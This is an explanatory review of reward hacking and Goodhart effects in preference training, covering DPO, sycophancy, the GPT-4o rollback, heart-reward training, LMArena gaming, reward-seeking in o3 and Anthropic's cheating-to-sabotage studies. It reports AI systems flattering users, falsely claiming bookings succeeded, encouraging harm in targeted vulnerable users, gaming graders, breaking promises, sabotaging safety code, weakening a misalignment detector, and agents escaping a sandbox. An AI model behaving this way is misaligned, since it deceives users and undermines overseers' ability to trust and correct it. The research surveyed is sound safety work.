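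With all three methods, performance rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, the models usually performed best after a quarter of the training data, and training on the rest made them worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest was more robust and showed little or no decline with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d*, the shape they found for best-of-*n*, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm the hump but don't establish which formula is right.

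The decline has a different cause here. A DPO policy learns only from the answers in its dataset, and many policies can fit those answers equally well. Suppose one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, and so does one that almost always gives C, an answer nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison and found that all three methods moved probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

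Developers can't easily predict the decline from training statistics. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at predicting preferences was clearly related to the quality of its summaries. Developers who use DPO therefore need to check the answers the policy generates during training, even though DPO itself doesn't require generating any. Correcting for length, a known weakness of DPO, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. This evidence comes from fairly small models and an automatic judge, which may be biased.

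### How far do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed an answer. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the largest KL divergence the policy may reach, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√(min{log *M*, *K*}).

The smaller of *K* and log *M* sets the limit. The policy can't make full use of the comparisons if *K* is small, and when log *M* is small, moving further from the starting policy doesn't help because the data don't show which direction is better.

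The law comes from a simplified model in which training means choosing from a long list of possible answers. Each answer's true value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share *p* of the answers is suitable, and the policy has to pick one of those. The starting policy's choice doesn't depend on the values, so the expected value of its answer is the mean of the distribution.

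One bound comes from *K*. A policy can only do well by making valuable answers more probable, and in a bell curve very valuable answers are rare, so favouring them takes a lot of divergence. A standard inequality makes this precise. For every positive number *t*,

gain ≤ *K*/*t* + *t* · σ²/2.

Setting *t* = √(2*K*)/σ minimises the right-hand side and gives gain ≤ σ√(2*K*). This explains why the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments at first rose in proportion to *d*, the square root of the divergence.

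The other bound comes from *M*. Each comparison involves two answers, so *M* comparisons reveal something about at most 2*M* of them. Any other answer is worth the average as far as the policy can tell. About 2*pM* of the compared answers suit a given prompt, and the policy can't do better than to pick the best of them. The highest of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with their number, and this gives

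gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

A simple procedure comes close to both bounds. Choose √(2*M*) answers and compare every pair once, which takes no more than *M* comparisons and puts them all in order. For each prompt, draw about exp(*K*) of the suitable ones at random and give the highest-ranked. The divergence is then at most *K*, and when *K* and the data are large, the gain is at least about

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(*p*√(2*M*))}).

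The square root inside the logarithm halves the logarithm, so the procedure gets within a factor of about √2 of the best possible gain. Noisy labels don't change the law, because if we rank the answers by how many comparisons each one wins, the loss from wrong labels shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

The proof uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate of each answer's value. An answer that nobody has compared therefore gets an average score, and optimising the proxy never does harm on average, so the proof has no peak followed by a decline. Real reward models can give uncompared answers very high scores. The law is therefore an upper limit on what the data can support, and a real policy can fall below it.

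### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a website where people compare chatbots, had a language model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers for comparison. They trained proxies on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each proxy to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They varied the strength of optimisation, using either best-of-*n* or reweighting the answers by the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and recorded the highest average gold score.

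The table shows how much of the variation in these peaks four formulas explained, for the smallest proxy and best-of-*n*:

| Peak grows in proportion to | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log *M*) | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| log *M* | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √*M* | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| *M* | 57.1% | 53.7% |

The larger proxies gave similar results, and with exact labels, √(log *M*) fit their results better than log *M* by a small but statistically significant margin. About a third of the noisy labels differed from the exact ones. The fit was good even though the true values didn't follow bell curves exactly.

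This is strong evidence that the benefit of more comparisons grows logarithmically, but weak evidence for the square root. Each fit uses only ten datasets and includes a free constant, and the two best formulas have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If they agree at both ends of that range, they differ in the middle by only about 4% of the total rise. Researchers would need far more data to tell them apart. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add as much benefit as the first under log *M*, but about 77% as much under √(log *M*).

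The law implies very slow progress as data is added. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500, but log *M* only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.53 to 3.55, an increase of about 40%. The measured peaks can rise by a different percentage because the law has a free constant. Doubling the square root from there would require raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, or about 8,000 billion billion. Results with human labels also point to slow growth, since Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data made their reward models only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

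Aouad and colleagues recommend letting *K* grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it is hard to get a specific value from this rule. For 300,000 comparisons, even if every answer suited every prompt, the two bounds would put the useful limit on *K* between about 6.7 and 13.3. In best-of-*n* sampling, those limits correspond to drawing 2,100 and 1.6 million answers. The fits test how the height of the peak depends on *M*, but they don't test whether the best *K* follows this rule.

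It is also somewhat unclear what *M* measured, because the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000, so the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had written, whereas reinforcement learning can move a policy towards unusual answers that the reward model scores incorrectly. The researchers name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

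### A score that ignores the answer

The proxies in these experiments all tracked quality to some extent at the start. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested a proxy that ignored quality. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, using a handwritten score that counted citations, legal jargon and words. During training the score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but the true reward (1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none) stayed close to zero throughout.

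The true reward stayed nearly flat even though the model mostly stopped giving recognisable answers. On 320 test questions, the share with a recognisable answer fell from 90% to 11%, which cut the share of correct answers from 50% to 7%. A model that guesses at random is right and wrong equally often, so it earns about 0 on average, the same as a model that never answers.

When the trained model did give a verdict, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, so it had not necessarily become worse at law. This is based on only about 35 answers, though, and in a smaller test accuracy fell. Many responses may have been cut off before the verdict, in which case the model had not necessarily learned to avoid giving one. The score rewarded length well beyond the limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the instructions asked for the verdict at the end, and by the end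 of training the responses filled the whole limit. Sahoo and Shenk suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit to check this.

They trained one model once, and the score used no human preferences, so the result can't show how much optimisation a learned reward can bear. It does show what can happen when optimisation acts only on length and style, and learned rewards can have the same bias. When an improvement made a summary shorter, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the improved version higher only about two thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three quarters of the time.

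## What happens when people's approval is the target?

Developers train chatbots on several kinds of approval, from paid raters' comparisons to users' thumbs-up clicks and heart emojis. Each is a proxy for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer was correct or helped the user. People often approve of answers for good reasons, so training on approval usually helps. But people can also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is the habit of telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful.

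### What raters and reward models preferred

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer could lower a chatbot's accuracy by up to 27%.

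To see whether human feedback encourages this, the researchers analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A formula based on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

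The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates how strongly the reward model favours false replies, because the corrections gave no details, while each sycophantic reply was the one a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

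People also usually preferred the explained corrections, but they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, so their mistakes came from not knowing the answer rather than from enjoying being agreed with. Users judging replies to their own beliefs may be more biased.

Optimising for Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake, but repeated mistakes and biased feedback both increased during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been its only source, but optimising for it did little to remove that sycophancy. In one test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic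 and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of its 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always prefers the truth, so the reward model often scored a sycophantic reply above an available truthful one.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it congratulated someone who had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

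OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. According to its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

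A made-up example shows how this can happen without any signal getting worse. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.92 to 0.72. If that weight drops to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.78 to 0.68.

The proxy here was a user's reaction to a single reply, and the true objective included what happened to that user afterwards. OpenAI's tests mostly missed the difference. Its automated evaluations had good results, but none of the ones it required before launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user signals. The trial was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down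 ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are the kinds of signal that flattery improves.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the model with only the thumbs signal removed, so the case against that signal is plausible but incomplete. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, went further than the company and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

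OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even when user trials look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. It also said users would be able to choose between several personalities, a feature that later caused a separate problem.

### Measuring sycophancy since then

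Testing for sycophancy requires defining it first. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways of measuring it in the research literature. None of these methods measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured when sycophancy appears. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from successive stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions dropped firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

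This fits the suspicion that training on preferences makes models give in, but doesn't prove it, because the further training also includes imitating example answers. Earlier measurements had found sycophancy in base models too. Yao and colleagues conclude that these are two behaviours with different origins, and that giving in during a conversation is the one that mostly develops after the base model is trained.

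Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy further into three proposed modes, which they studied in 948 situations involving social pressure. The modes produced such similar text that a classifier given only the text identified them correctly just 57.8% of the time. From the 14th layer onwards, however, a straight dividing line separated the modes perfectly in the model's internal activity. Part of this separation may reflect differences between the situations, since each mode was strongest on different inputs. If the modes are distinct, a model's overall sycophancy score could improve while one of them gets worse.

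Personalisation seems to add to the problem. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2026 that features that adapt a chatbot to one user over repeated sessions can make it more flattering. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy in GPT-4o, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

### Training on hearts

Meta has run a more controlled test of how users' reactions affect a model. Users of its chatbot can give a reply a heart, or "love" reaction, and about one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week.

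The reward model's average score predicted the change in hearts during live tests very well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier chatbot versions that had not been trained to earn hearts. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

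| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they finish a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the policy learned to say goodbye. This is causal Goodhart, because pleasant conversations lead to both a farewell and a heart, but saying goodbye early doesn't make a conversation pleasant. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone also became more cheerful, but their replies didn't get longer.

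The 28% increase was from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The smaller increase is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. Hearts were both the training target and the measure used in the live test, so the test can't show that users were more satisfied. Han and colleagues regard hearts as a practical proxy for satisfaction, and thought the lower weight struck a healthy balance. They also found that the reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals.

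### Raters who try to be right

Someone who taps a heart to like an answer isn't trying to check it, but paid evaluators can be told to look for mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes those mistakes harder to find. The true objective was correctness, which the researchers could measure.

In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In the other task, a second model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had typically written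 two or three simple tests for each program.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows the results before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
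|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. After RLHF, the evaluators in the first case were wrong more than half the time. Evaluators still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs than before. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

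However, the training set-up had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The policy saw only the opening of each story, which was too little to determine the right answer in about 87% of cases. Training could therefore make the policy's answers more persuasive but not more accurate.

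They repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full story, used a newer base model and let the policy reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the policy did little better than guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, as around 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short. A tight limit on the length of programs may also have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

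Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a discussion of the critique. They pointed out that popular training software often cuts texts short. They said they had withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because real people don't have time to check long documents either. This is a reasonable case to study, and it resembles the one described by Lang and colleagues, where evaluators see only part of what happened. But the original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention these restrictions.

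The human results still show how persuasive a policy can become when it can't find the right answer and its reward model can't verify answers. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where being right is often the easiest way to win approval. The critique also leaves questions open, because Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

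### Treating some users differently

A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. With users, the conversation often reveals what sort of person the user is. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how a policy uses this information. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users played by other language models.

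The first experiments included only users who could be won over by bad behaviour. When a ticket-booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage violence and drug use when the user wanted encouragement. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with even their most extreme views. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

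The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement instead, the model learned to identify those users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice.

A small minority of users is enough to reward a model for giving bad advice. Suppose 98 users out of 100 approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everybody sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everybody gets 2. A model that can tell the users apart and gives each what they approve of gets all 100. The majority's feedback doesn't discourage this, because the majority never receives the bad advice.

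In the training conversations, the background information described the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. This made them easy to spot, but the researchers found that the model could also learn to target them without such an explicit description. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change when 2% of users were vulnerable, as the trained model scored the same as the original. Filtering out harmful conversations during training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips instead.

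The main limitation is that all the users were simulated. The researchers decided how vulnerable users would respond, and they acknowledge that one setting, in which people reliably enjoy the results of a harmful choice, is unrealistic. The experiment shows that a policy can find and exploit a small group if that group rewards it for harmful behaviour. We don't know how many real users would do so, or how easily a policy could distinguish them from other users. Larger models from Google's Gemma family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour, so the effect isn't specific to one small model.

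### A Llama 4 version built for voters

Developers can also target approval deliberately. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, shows people two anonymous answers to their own question and ranks models by the votes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on this leaderboard, which put the model in second place. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in its launch text, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog. This was not the version people could download.

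LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's contests, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The downloadable version later ranked 32nd on LMArena's leaderboard.

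Votes were the proxy, and the true objective was a model's usefulness to the people who would build on it. With LMArena's setting that adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. Presentation therefore explains some of its success but probably not all of it, since fifth is still far above 32nd. The gap may be smaller than it looks from the ranks, because the scores of neighbouring models often differ very little.

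People disagree about how much blame Meta deserves. Despite its headline, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions. LMArena changed its policies after the dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study, attributes some of the leaderboard's unreliability to design choices and concessions to large providers that accumulated over time.

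The voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, so the votes were an accurate record of which answer people liked better after a brief comparison. But readers of the leaderboard took them as a measure of which model was better.

### The goblins

A reward can also represent a style that users have chosen. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language and enthusiasm about science. OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage this style. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how that reward led the models to mention goblins often.

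ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins first became noticeable in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

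The cause became clearer with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for answers with those words.

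The true objective was a playful, knowledgeable style, and a creature metaphor is one easy way to sound playful. The reward evidently gave too much credit for it. (The figure of 76.2% counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the extra credit was.)

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. One explanation is that the same network produces both kinds of answer, so an adjustment made for one can change the other. OpenAI's evidence for this is that the two rates rose together. A stronger test would be to train the same model without the Nerdy reward and see whether mentions of goblins still rise.

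The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse models' answers as training examples:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these mention goblins.
2. Training makes such answers more common.
3. Developers collect some of the model's answers as examples for later training.
4. A model that imitates these examples mentions goblins more readily from the start.

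Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of training multiplies this rate by 1.5. If each new model starts from the previous one's answers, the rate after five rounds is about 7.6 in 1,000. A KL penalty wouldn't prevent this, because each new starting model has already picked up the habit. The loop can continue after the original reward is gone if later rewards mildly favour the same words or the old examples stay in the data.

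OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. In March 2026 it withdrew the Nerdy personality, and it later removed the faulty reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention the creatures unless they were relevant. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

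## Do models come to pursue the score itself?

ChatGPT could have picked up its goblin habit without any notion of a reward. A more capable model might instead learn that something scores its answers, work out what earns a high score, and produce that. Researchers call whatever does the scoring the *grader*, which can be a reward model, a set of software tests or a monitoring system.

Unlike reward hacking, which is a behaviour, *reward-seeking* is a reason for behaving. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, define it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly disregarded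 the user to satisfy the grader.

Taking shortcuts and seeking reward can occur separately in a model. A coding model that always skips difficult tests may do so out of habit, without any idea of what its grader rewards. A model that seeks reward will do honest work if its grader catches every shortcut, because only honest work scores well. Sycophancy can likewise be a habit or a deliberate attempt to win approval.

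### Why the two kinds of model look alike

Compare a model that pursues what its developers want with one that pursues the grader's approval:

| Situation | Pursues developers' aims | Pursues the grader's approval |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards honest work | Works honestly | Works honestly |
| The grader rewards a shortcut | Works honestly and scores lower | Takes the shortcut |
| Nobody is grading | Works honestly | Hard to predict |

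In the first row, the two models produce the same outputs, so they get the same scores and training can't favour either one. In the second row, training favours the reward-seeker.

When a model has learned the wrong goal, developers usually add examples in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. For example, if a game-playing system has learned to run to the right because the coin was always there, moving the coin exposes the mistake. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also does well on the new examples. Højmark and colleagues worry that further training may only teach it what earns reward in those situations.

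Reward-seeking does no harm when the grader is accurate, and may even make a model more useful. The theorems on capable agents concern inaccurate graders. A reward-seeker's wish for approval also gives it no guidance when no grader is present. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that other motives, such as wanting to be deployed, could do equally well in training. It argues that pure reward-seekers would probably be noticeable at first, but that these other motives bring different risks.

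### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Checking a model's written reasoning for reward-seeking can miss cases, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but acted to suit the grader in 39% to 42%. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may suspect it is being tested. One model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

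Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs instead, using *synthetic document finetuning*. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as articles, memos and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict this text, much as it originally learned from ordinary text. The documents described what somebody preferred but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

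A single new belief would leave the result ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code, and starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority:

1. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers A and the company's leadership prefers B.
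2. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers count how often each one does A.

If the first copy does A more often, the model gives more weight to the grader than to the leadership. If neither authority matters to it, the two rates should be about equal. A rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers mostly compared log-odds:

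gap = log[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − log[*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two copies' rates of doing A.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests. The version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

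### Promises during o3's training

The researchers then studied versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Ratio of the odds |
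|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In the right-hand condition, the late version nearly always kept its promise, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted the task completed. Its honesty therefore followed what the grader supposedly rewarded rather than what the company wanted. The 87% was close to the rate before the model had seen any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty accounted for most of the difference between the conditions. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

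The same trend appeared for harmless matters of coding style. Over four saved versions of the model and 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew, whether the opposing authority was the users, the leadership or, as a control, European Union law. Gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authorities in general. This growth was clear on short programming tasks and the promise test, but uneven on two other tests that the researchers examined closely.

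They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On short tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned more than those specific cheats.

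This is strong evidence that the late version of o3 responded to beliefs about its grader, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning generally has this effect, because it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers had to adjust their procedure many times before it worked reliably, so if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, that result would be hard to interpret.

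### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In 2024, Anthropic tested whether small acts of cheating lead to larger ones. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating, then gave it a chance to alter its own reward. It did so in a small fraction of trials. The tasks were artificial, so the experiment did not show whether ordinary training could have similar effects.

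In a November 2025 study, Anthropic trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its real training process where cheating was possible. It trained a comparison model on the same tasks while discouraging cheating. Once the first model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts, it also behaved worse on all six tests for misalignment. When it worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. According to The Decoder, it also produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection.

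Training with human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming. Perhaps it had learned what earns approval in a chat, and this didn't carry over to code.

The effects also depended on what the training instructions said about cheating. When the instructions allowed it, the model still learned to cheat, but its other misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. When they strictly forbade it, a model that learned to cheat anyway was more likely to sabotage and lie. Two models that both cheat can therefore generalise very differently, perhaps because one has learned that it breaks rules and the other that it does what people permit.

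Anthropic returned to the subject in August 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, it again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misalignment.

### Code graders and human preferences

Most of this evidence does not concern learned human preferences. In Højmark and colleagues' documents, the grader was an automatic system for scoring code. Redwood Research's models learned to cheat on software tests, and Anthropic's study of November 2025 used coding tasks. That study used human feedback only as an attempted remedy.

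Another Anthropic experiment, from 2025, is much closer to RLHF. Researchers taught a model about errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also began exploiting other errors it had been taught about, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. This shows that a model can pursue high scores from a reward model, but not that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, because the researchers deliberately supplied both the knowledge and the incentive.

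Reward-seeking is plausibly more common in coding, because programming tasks often contain visible clues to how the grader works, such as the tests the code must pass, and conversations rarely do. Højmark and colleagues nevertheless think that a model trained with human feedback might be most aware of its grader in conversation. Most of their measurements come from programming tasks, so the question remains open.

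### How often do current models cheat?

Tests by outside organisations usually measure cheating but don't establish why it happens. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. That month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

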